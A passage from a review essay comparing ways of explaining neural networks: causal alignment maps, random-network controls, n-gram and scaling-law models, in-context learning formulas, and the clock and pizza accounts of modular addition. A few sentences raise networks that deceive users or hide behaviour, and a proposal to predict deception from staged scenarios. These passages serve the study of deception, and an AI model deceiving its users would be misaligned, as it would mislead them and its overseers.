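*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) suggests grouping together all alignments that yield the same interpretation. This would make the numbers less alarming by removing duplicates, but different algorithms would still be counted separately. The paper also points out that a trivial circuit always exists, in which one variable does all the computation and the other hidden variables are constant.

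Méloux and his co-authors consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe a system with different quantities but make the same predictions. Hertz would have been content with that. But the comparison holds only if rival explanations of a network also make the same predictions about everything anyone will want to predict, and two explanations that have passed the same tests may predict different results for the next one.

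### Testing explanations against random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to come out positive by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on networks has the same weakness and propose a test for it. Researchers should apply their method to the trained network and then to many copies with random weights. The method's result counts as evidence only if few of the copies do as well. If B is the number of copies and b the number that score at least as high as the trained network, the probability to report is

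p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.05.

An earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), compared trained and untrained image networks in the same way to test methods for highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly influence a network's output. It also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels.

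To demonstrate the test, the dead-salmon team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer. But no layer reliably outperformed 100 random copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a rising trend. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words that enter the network.

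Sutter's eight-layer maps would fail this test, since they scored 100 per cent on randomly initialised language models. A randomly initialised copy is also a natural control for rotations, because Geiger's team raised agreement in untrained networks with very wide layers. The control takes little compute and shows whether training contributed anything to the result.

Agreement under intervention does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The dead-salmon paper calls correcting such errors a low bar and traces the deeper problem to two causes. The first is that researchers may allow too many kinds of explanation, so that several fit the same data, and they can fix this by allowing fewer. The second is that a network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, in which case researchers need more varied interventions to tell them apart. Testing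 only a subset of the interventions never helps, because every explanation that fits the full set perfectly also fits the subset.

If several explanations still fit after all this, the authors recommend reporting all of them. They reject the idea that a network has one correct explanation regardless of purpose, but add that anyone who accepts it needs evidence that singles out one explanation.

### The reply from prediction

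Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter's theorem and keep their minimal notion of carrying out an algorithm, under which a network carries out an algorithm if it can be controlled in the algorithm's terms. The theorem then shows how easily such claims can be true. It also provides a method for controlling the network, at least in principle.

They deny that every true claim of this kind explains something. A network will receive inputs that nobody has tested, just as the child meets arrows after doing the pairs task with faces, and a map built like the one in the proof has no entry for them. People may also want to know how the network will behave after more training. Such predictions require the algorithm's variables to have what Geiger and colleagues describe as vehicles native to the system, meaning that the network itself uses the states that carry their values.

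One of Sutter's own experiments supports this reply. Agreement was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to find the map. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the network handles names in general.

For positive evidence, Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who used only linear maps to locate variables in language models. The variables helped them predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model had to say whether a price lay between two others, and the altered version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. According to Geiger and colleagues, the models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to the existing algorithm, and the method worked in cases where other prediction methods could fail. The reply needs this kind of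 result, but the work covers only linear maps and doesn't compare them with more flexible ones.

Geiger and colleagues also remark that Sutter's team found suitable maps very hard to learn, even with reversible networks. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the search succeeded easily for M and for the task with names. The difficulty of finding contrived maps therefore does little to rule them out.

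Testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because the false carry record in Llama passed on sums that the search had not used. The unused neuron for gender would still record gender in any number of new sentences, and the diagonal swap would still work. Tests on changed versions of the task are stricter, but a combination of two stable directions could pass some of those too.

### Which limits can researchers justify?

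An independent reason for limiting the map has to come from the network or the purpose of the study, not from a preference for one candidate. The usual argument for linear maps comes from the network. Neurons start from weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use anything that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger and colleagues consider this a plausible heuristic, but expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system and task. The heuristic has exceptions, such as the small networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector. The argument also shows only that the network could use a quantity, and a parasite feature depends on the gap between what a layer makes available and what later layers do with it.

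The limit suggested by Cao and Yamins's work is to allow only maps of the kind that translate between networks with different starting weights. This would rule out the table in Sutter's proof, but probably not parasite features, because networks trained on the same text may share the same unused directions.

Researchers could also use random networks to set the limit, making the map more flexible only until it starts to succeed on untrained copies of the network. On the task with names, that would exclude the eight-layer map. They would have to find the limit again for each task and layer, and maps within it might miss a variable that the network does store in a complicated way.

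Because none of these limits is decisive, some recent work focuses on what researchers should report and test besides the score. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. For causal abstraction, it lists "alignment faithfulness", the assumption that the correspondence between the network and the small model still holds during interventions.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience, where an intervention often shows that a part matters without showing what it does. If researchers briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song is disturbed for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced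 region does.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers to say what operation a part performs, and then predict which other internal quantities an intervention will change, when, and which it will leave alone. This advice also applies to alignment maps, although they don't discuss them. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't measure whether the stated operation or any of these predictions is right. In Sutter's proof, the builder can choose any activations that lead to the right answer, and requiring later quantities to match the way the network normally represents them would remove much of that freedom.

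Combining interventions can distinguish explanations that a single intervention cannot. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of its brain become active. The plan might depend on one side alone, on both sides together or on either. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could therefore hold the plan and restore it to the other. Researchers can run the same kind of test far more easily on a learned network, by deleting each place where a variable seems to be stored, separately and then together.

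## How well do small models that ignore the parts predict what networks do?

Alignment maps are a problem only for claims that a variable is located inside the network. Some small models involve no such claim. They predict a network's outputs, or the course of its training, from the training text, the prompt or a few settings. Researchers can test them without mapping activations to variables, and Hertz would not have objected to them as long as their predictions came true.

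### Rules that count words

Language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, so one guess is that they reproduce its statistics. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the most recent ones in the training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely such rules match a transformer's predictions.

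Nguyen's rules use up to seven of the latest tokens. A rule can keep each token, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. Suppose the text ends in "the tired dog". A rule with a wildcard in the middle matches every place in the training text where "the" is followed by any token and then "dog". If there are 200 matches and "slept" follows 30 of them, the rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.15. With seven tokens, these choices produce several hundred different rules.

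One target network had 160 million weights and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by other language models, and another had 1.4 billion weights and was trained on Wikipedia. For each prediction on new text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's, then checked whether the two had the same most likely next token. For comparison, a single fixed rule always used the longest run of recent tokens that occurred in the training text. The table gives the percentage of predictions on which the rule and the network matched.

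| Tokens of context | Stories, best rule | Stories, fixed rule | Wikipedia, best rule | Wikipedia, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| 3 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 43.7 |
| 7 | 78.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 43.9 |

Picking the rules by a slightly different measure of closeness raises the best results to 79 per cent for the stories and 68 per cent for Wikipedia.

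Much of this high agreement depends on how the rule is chosen. As the context grows from three to seven tokens, agreement on Wikipedia rises by 16 points for the best rule but by only one point for the fixed rule. Nguyen picks the best rule after seeing the network's answer, and so calls the rules a description rather than an explanation, which would let us say in advance which rule applies. Some agreement is also unsurprising because the rules and the network are predicting the same text, and the story network's top prediction is the actual next token about 70 per cent of the time.

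A set of rules can also match the network's likeliest token trivially. If every word in the vocabulary had a rule that predicted it with certainty, some rule would match whatever the network predicted. Nguyen therefore also compared the full lists of probabilities, using half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. On the stories, the average distance to the best rule falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so longer rules capture more of what the network does but still miss a good deal. Nguyen also found that when networks trained on the same data in different orders make nearly the same prediction, some rule usually comes close to it, even if the context is rare.

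Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did without the choice of rule. They used one formula for every word, a weighted sum of three quantities:

- how common the word is;
- how likely it is after the four words before it, according to counts;
- how close its meaning is to the meanings of the preceding words.

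They fitted the weights of this sum separately to each of more than 1,400 snapshots of networks taken during training. Early on, when a network mostly reproduces word frequencies, the formula explains between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in the log probabilities that the network gives to words. That share then falls, though it stays above half even for the largest network, which had 12 billion weights. It falls most in the largest networks, as they begin to do well on standard tests, so the formula fits best before a network has most of the abilities that people would want to explain.

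Taking the word counts from another large collection instead of the network's own training text also made little difference. The formula may therefore capture general facts about English more than what a particular network learned from its data.

Later studies also found limits to what word-sequence counts can predict. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, gave networks 3,085 unfinished sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The rank correlation between the networks' probabilities and scores based on counts of five-word sequences was 0.57 for a network with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested whether language models could follow the rules of invented languages. For two of the tasks, word-sequence counts from eight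 large collections of training text did not predict the correct answers. Nguyen had expected limits of this kind, noting that a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics requires more than associations between particular tokens.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

N-gram rules leave out whatever a network learns from the prompt. A language model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predicted how small transformers do this by working out what an ideal learner biased toward simplicity would do.

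In the simplest task, someone draws coloured balls from an urn, putting each one back, and the network has to predict the next colour. Every training sequence comes from one of D urns, each with its own mix of colours. Two strategies make sense. A memoriser assumes that the balls come from one of the D training urns and averages the urns' colour mixes, weighting each by how likely that urn is given the draws so far. A generaliser assumes that any mix is possible and predicts from the colour counts in the prompt, adding one to each count so that it never rules a colour out.

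Suppose the balls are red or blue and there are two training urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent. The draws so far are red, red and blue. The first urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The memoriser therefore assigns a probability of 0.72 to the first urn and predicts red with probability 0.70. The generaliser uses the count of two reds in three draws and predicts red with probability (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.60.

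Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the network's output will be a mixture,

w × (memoriser's prediction) + (1 − w) × (generaliser's prediction).

The weight is w = 1 / (1 + e^−η), where

η = γN^(1−α) (L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2 (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

N is the number of training steps. L_gen and L_mem are the average errors of the two strategies on the training sequences, and K_gen and K_mem are their complexities. The first term measures how much better the memoriser fits the data. It grows with training, but more slowly than N, because a network's error falls more and more slowly as it sees more examples. The second term is a fixed penalty for the more complex strategy. When the two terms are equal, w is one half.

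Early in training the penalty dominates and the network should generalise. If training goes on long enough, the better fit wins and the network should memorise. More urns make the memoriser more complex, since it has to store them all, and so delay the change. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which it happens:

N\* = [ln 2 (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ(L_gen − L_mem))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would quadruple the training time. With enough urns, the two strategies make almost the same predictions, so the difference in error approaches zero and the network may never switch.

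None of this requires looking at the network's weights. Both strategies are formulas, so anyone can run them on the training sequences to find their errors. Nobody can compute complexity exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data for each strategy and taking the size of the smallest file. Only α, β and γ depend on the network. The researchers fitted these to the network's outputs for some combinations of training time and task variety, then predicted its outputs for the others.

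The predictions were very accurate. For the urns, their rank correlation with the networks' outputs averaged 0.97 across 72 sets of results with different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. The formula explained 97 per cent of the variance on a task of fitting a linear equation to examples, and it agreed with the network 92 per cent of the time on a classification task.

The formula also correctly predicted that networks trained on a great many tasks would drift slowly back towards memorising, whereas earlier work had concluded that they only ever move towards generalising. As the formula predicted, the time to the switch grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, although the last two switches measured strayed from the predicted curve.

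Wurgaft and colleagues believe that this predictive power supports the account's faithfulness to the network. It does support the claim about outputs, but it doesn't show how the network calculates them. Suppose w is 0.25 in the example above, so that the formula predicts a probability of 0.625 for red. The network might calculate 0.70 and 0.60 separately and mix them, or it might reach 0.625 in a single calculation that contains neither number. The formula fits both cases equally well, so an engineer who wanted to erase the memorised urns, perhaps because they held private data, would not learn from the formula where to look or whether there is anything separate to erase.

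*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a study of a similar switch, suggests that the two strategies are not always so independent. The network in the study could solve its training task from its weights or from the prompt, and it eventually settled on a combination of the two. The strategies also helped each other develop. A weighted average of two fixed strategies cannot account for either finding. However, the task was different, and the result does not refute the formula where it has been shown to work.

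The formula covers only small transformers, prompts like those used in training, and tasks where two strategies account for nearly everything the network does. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that adding more strategies would be straightforward. But a language model trained on web text has no known list of training tasks, so it is unclear how to write down its memoriser.

### Laws of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope for small models with much wider scope. They argue that a theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge. Like the physics of gases, it would predict totals and averages rather than follow each weight.

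Their main example of a solvable case is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one table of weights after another and never replaces negative values with zero. Mathematicians can break the relation between its inputs and the desired outputs into independent components, each with a strength s. In data about living things, the strongest component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

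With two layers, the network's version of a component has a strength u = ab, where a comes from the first layer and b from the second. Training reduces the error (s − ab)²/2. Each layer's weight changes at a rate proportional to the weight in the other layer, so if a and b start out equal,

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The rate depends on u itself, so a component grows very slowly while it is small and then grows quickly. If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at u = 0.001, the equation predicts that the network learns half of the strong component by time 1.04 and half of the weak one by time 3.45. At time 1.5 it has learned 98 per cent of the strong component and 2 per cent of the weak one. In a network with one layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and both components would reach the halfway mark at almost the same time, so the delay between them comes from depth.

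*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) worked out the case of deep linear networks and showed that their error plateaus for long periods and then drops suddenly, as in ordinary networks. According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also reproduce many patterns in how infants learn concepts, such as gradually splitting broad categories into finer ones.

The solution is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the starting weights line up with the components, and the training steps are tiny. A more serious limit is that a linear network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it could never learn the pairs task. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but for them the equation is only a guide to what to expect.

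Other laws come from measurement. One concerns the curvature of a network's error, meaning how sharply the error rises around the current weights in the steepest direction. When engineers train a network on all its data at every step, this curvature climbs and then levels off near 2 divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate of 0.02, it settles near 100. Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If the error is shaped like a bowl with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − 0.02c. When c is above 100, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. In a real network, the overshooting pushes the weights towards a flatter region, which lowers the curvature again.

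### A scaling law derived from text

Scaling laws are the best-known laws of training. For networks of the same general design, the error on new text falls as a power of the amount of training text, the number of weights or the amount of computation. Engineers have used these laws for years to plan large training runs without knowing what sets the exponents.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived the exponent for training text from two properties of the text:

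1. Tokens further apart are less strongly correlated. At a distance of n tokens, the correlation is proportional to n^−β.
2. Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. The part of the uncertainty that more context could still remove is proportional to n^−γ after n tokens.

A network can learn to use a correlation only if it stands out from chance. In a sample of P tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√P. The longest usable distance is therefore the n at which n^−β equals 1/√P, which makes it proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the second property gives

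avoidable error ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The measured γ was 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles, so doubling the context removes about 20 per cent of the avoidable uncertainty in the stories and 17 per cent in the articles. If β were 1 for the stories, training on a hundred times as much text would let the network use contexts ten times as long, and its avoidable error would fall by about half. Using the values of β they measured, Cagnetta and colleagues predicted exponents that closely matched those of the transformers they trained on each collection.

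The prediction comes mostly from the text, but long contexts are too numerous to count, so the team estimated γ from the errors of trained networks. Still, three transformer designs gave consistent values, and the team adjusted no number to fit the scaling curve itself. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models, so the learner's design matters even though it doesn't appear in the formula. Simon and colleagues count the result as progress, but say that no theory can yet predict such exponents reliably across realistic settings.

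A scaling law predicts a network's average error over all tokens. It holds equally well whether that error falls because the network gets better at predicting commas or because it gets better at chemistry. A developer therefore cannot use the law to predict which questions the next network will answer correctly, or whether two networks with the same average error make the same mistakes.

### Do unlike networks behave alike?

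Laws that ignore a network's parts would make sense if networks with different parts mostly ended up behaving the same way. Batterman and Rice would count a minimal model as an explanation under the same condition.

Simon and colleagues have collected evidence that networks with different designs often behave similarly. Convolutional networks and transformers have quite different designs, but they recognise images about equally well when trained with the same data, computation and methods. Image generators turn random noise into pictures, and generators of different designs turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures. Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the probabilities that any two of these networks gave to words had a correlation of at least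 0.93.

This evidence concerns outputs, and the same outputs can come from different internal workings, as with M and M\*. Evidence about activations is harder to interpret. Networks with different starting weights, sizes and designs often develop similar patterns of activation, and the better language models perform, the more their activations resemble those of networks trained on images. However, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity, which is another form of the alignment map problem.

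If the similarity is real, it probably comes from the data, since that is what these networks share. A small model could then predict a great deal about a network from its training text and very little else, but it would be useless for questions about how one network differs from the rest.

### Can laws of training reach the mechanisms that matter?

Critics of learning mechanics think the important questions are about individual networks. They point out that even if the programme succeeds completely, it will not reveal what algorithm a given network has learned, and an auditor could not use it to check a network for hidden behaviour. One critic compares this to a fact about the brain: each neuron that fires must, on average, make about one other neuron fire, or activity would die out or grow into a seizure. This is true of every working brain, but it does not help anyone find out what a person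 is thinking.

They also object that the theory has mostly recovered facts that people already knew. The main exception is a method for setting the learning rate. Normally the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at full size, which takes a lot of computation. The theory shows how to rescale a network's settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small network. The critics reply that people could have discovered this by trial and error, or with a much simpler model. That may be so, but the method does predict the effect of an intervention, in this case on the training set-up rather than on an activation.

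Some sceptics conclude that theorists should study the data instead of the training process. Others answer that data alone cannot explain learning, since not everything exposed to the same text learns from it.

Simon and colleagues concede much of the main objection. They expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level" to settle what a network's parts mean, and they leave that work to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own theory to physics. The disagreement is therefore more about how valuable the laws are than about what they can do. A developer who has to choose a learning rate has good reason to want them, but someone who suspects a particular network of deceiving its users needs a different method.

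### A short rule for a simulated neuron

Neuroscience offers a method for predicting a particular behaviour of a particular system. A group of neuroscientists built very detailed simulations of neurons in the rat's cortex, with thousands of parameters for the shape of each cell and the channels in its membrane. They then tried to simplify only what the cells do when something touches a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat, searching for the fewest features of the input that would predict when a cell fires.

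They began without a hypothesis about what the cell computes. After trying various ways of grouping its synapses, the points where it receives signals, they settled on three properties: how recently each was active, how far it lay from the cell body, and whether it encouraged or discouraged firing. A computer then looked for the weights that gave the best predictions. The result was a rule of the form

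chance of firing = f(sum over active synapses of distance weight × time weight − penalty for recent firing),

where synapses that discourage firing count as negative and f turns the total into a probability. The rule predicted the simulated cell's firing with 97 per cent accuracy. Seven simulated neurons with very different shapes and channels all followed a rule of this form, with slightly different weights.

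The accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline, because always answering "no" predicts a neuron that seldom fires quite well. The agreement among the seven cells is more informative, since it suggests that their differences in shape and channels matter little in this situation. The rule keeps more structure than a scaling law because it refers to real synapses and their positions, so an experimenter could use it to work out what happens if some signals arrive later. But it cannot predict the effect of a drug that blocks potassium channels, and questions of that kind led Kaplan and Craver to demand that models match the parts.

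One of the neuroscientists has proposed using the same procedure on artificial networks. Researchers would pick a situation that matters for safety, such as one in which deceiving the user would help a network reach a goal, and search for the few input features that predict what it does. The proposal includes no results from an artificial network, and the procedure could be harder to use on one for two reasons. The neuroscientists needed quite some time to find a good way of grouping synapses, and there are probably many more ways to group the features of a prompt. Their rule also holds only for the situation they chose. When a rat moves its whiskers actively, predicting the same neurons takes additional features. Similarly, a rule fitted to staged opportunities for deception might leave out features needed to predict what a network does in real ones.

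## What goes wrong when a small model matches outputs but not workings?

A small model can predict a network's outputs well on one set of inputs and badly on another, as the whisker rule does once the rat starts moving its whiskers. People who require a structural match see such failures as support for their view, but there are two other possible explanations. The model may be right for a narrower range of inputs than the researchers claimed. Or the researchers may have tested too few of its predictions, in which case more varied tests would have exposed the error without anyone comparing the model's parts with the network's.

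### Simplified copies that fail on new inputs

Researchers often study a network by reducing its activations to a few directions, plotting them and inferring the network's algorithm from the plot. This assumes that the network would behave much the same if it used only the simplified activations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by replacing the activations in small transformers with simplified ones and running the altered models on unfamiliar inputs.

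They simplified one attention head at a time. A head computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key, and gives most weight to the tokens whose keys best fit the current token's query. The team altered this step in three ways:

- keeping only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most;
- sorting the keys and queries into clusters and replacing each with the centre of its cluster;
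- giving all the weight to the single best-fitting token.

The directions and clusters came from a sample of 1,000 training sequences. The third change needed no data.

In the main task, the networks read strings of brackets such as ( [ ] { } ) and predicted the closing ones. A closing bracket must match the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. There were 20 bracket types, and the training strings were nested at most ten levels deep. The first layer appeared to compute each token's depth, and the second used the depth to find the bracket that needed closing. The team simplified the head in the second layer.

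Some test strings had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but with different bracket types. On these, a copy that kept only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably. On deeper strings, where the original got about 75 per cent right, a copy with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12 on cases the original handled. The copy that attended to a single token matched the original except on the deeper strings, where it did slightly better, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the network.

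Friedman and colleagues think the simplified keys and queries kept only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That may be enough for familiar strings, but new ones require finer distinctions.

The team found a similar gap in larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplifying a head changed these networks' predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for tasks that require precision, such as completing a name that appeared earlier in the function. One head seemed to do much of this copying. When the team simplified it, agreement with the original network on repeated names fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket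 comes next.

These failures are weak evidence that a small model's parts must match the network's. Only one head was changed in each copy, so each shared nearly all the original's parts. The simplified head's attention pattern resembled the original's more closely on familiar bracket strings than on new ones, so comparing the workings on familiar strings would have been just as misleading as comparing the outputs. The results mainly show that the copies matched the original on a narrower range of inputs than they seemed to. Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplifications to more varied data would close some of the gap. But they point out that a feature the network depends on may account for very little of the variation in its activations, and a method that keeps only the largest variations could then discard it however varied the data. To prevent that, researchers would need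 to know what the network uses the feature for.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Testing more varied inputs cannot distinguish two procedures that give the same answer to every possible input. M and M\* are such a pair, but philosophers designed them to make a point. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that ordinary training can produce such pairs too. Their networks added two numbers between 0 and 58 and gave the remainder after division by 59, much as a clock starts again after 12. Some were ordinary one-layer transformers, and others had constant attention, which gave both numbers the same weight whatever their values. Both designs reached perfect accuracy.

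Earlier research had attributed a procedure now known as the clock to the ordinary design. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees, the sum 10 + 3 goes like this:

1. Turn 10 into an angle of 300°, whose cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87. Turn 3 into 90°, whose cosine and sine are 0 and 1.
2. Multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle: cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
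3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its place on the clock and this point. The point lies at 30°, so 1 o'clock gets the top score of 1, while 12 and 2 o'clock get 0.87.

The second procedure, the pizza, averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, half the 30° angle of 1 o'clock. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, the average is (−0.93, −0.25), on the same line through the centre but on the other side. All pairs with the same sum fall on one line, and the lines for different sums divide the disc like cuts through a pizza. The network only has to find the right line, whichever side the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The clock procedure requires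 multiplying one input by the other, which is harder without flexible attention.

The pizza method works less well when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The distance of the average from the centre is |cos(d/2)|, where d is the angle between the two numbers. This is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For 10 and 4, which are exactly opposite, the average is the centre itself, so it doesn't show which line is the right one. A network that works with 59 numbers has no exactly opposite pairs. It also uses several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

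Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the procedures. The pizza's score for the correct answer shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, while the clock's is the same for every pair. Their first measure, distance irrelevance, is the average spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the numbers explains most of the variation. It was 0.17 for a typical network with constant attention and 0.85 for an ordinary one. A second measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in the first number's coordinates and in the second's. The pizza treats both numbers alike, and the two responses had a similarity of 99 per cent in the network with constant attention, against 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

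The team also removed all but one circle from each network. The accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to zero for pairs with certain differences, as the pizza formula predicts, whereas the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Used as a small model of the network with constant attention, the clock would predict every sum correctly but not the effect of this intervention. The clock formula would also seem quite good by a common measure, because it explained about 75 per cent of the variance in that network's scores on a single circle. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent.

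This is much better evidence against relying on output agreement than the failures of the simplified copies, because testing more sums could not have revealed the mistake. But it does not show that a small model must match the network part by part, since an intervention was enough to tell the procedures apart, and so was the first measure, which uses only the network's scores.

### Are the clock and the pizza the same procedure?

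Later work has cast doubt on the contrast itself. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks of each design and examined all the neurons that use the same circle together. Before the step that replaces negative values with zero, the value of a typical first-layer neuron is close to

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′),

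where A and B are the angles of the two numbers and φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice the pizza's average. The shifts were nearly equal in both designs. Even in an ordinary network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in such a group, as the pizza predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

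They also applied the two older measures to their own networks. The designs overlapped on both measures, though the second still showed a marked difference between the designs. Some neurons in the ordinary networks also responded directly to the sum of the two numbers. The designs are therefore more alike than they first seemed, but not identical.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both procedures. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network likewise narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that circle,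 and the network combines several circles to pick out one number. At this level, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

Papers from 2026 still differ in how they describe networks that learn modular arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) treats the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures reach. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies, which correspond to the circles. These descriptions are compatible if they concern different levels of detail. In that case, whether two networks have the same workings depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

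A small model can specify the right algorithm and still leave out something that matters. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, used many different methods to train networks without attention on the same addition task. Every method that led to correct answers on new pairs produced the same circular computation, and none produced the pizza. But the number of neurons involved varied widely. Standard training used the equivalent of 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, by a measure based on their outgoing weights. A method that gave each neuron an equally strong training signal used 254, with test accuracy of 97.6 per cent instead of 99.8. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons were more robust to random deletion of neurons, while the others later learned subtraction about twice as fast. A small model that specifies only the algorithm could not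 predict either difference.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

New tasks, such as subtraction for the addition networks, can also reveal whether a network has learned more than its original task required. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's laws, so judged by outputs alone, Newtonian mechanics is an excellent small model of the network.

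The team then tested whether the network would generalise as Newton's laws require. They trained it a little further, this time to predict the force on each planet, which is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

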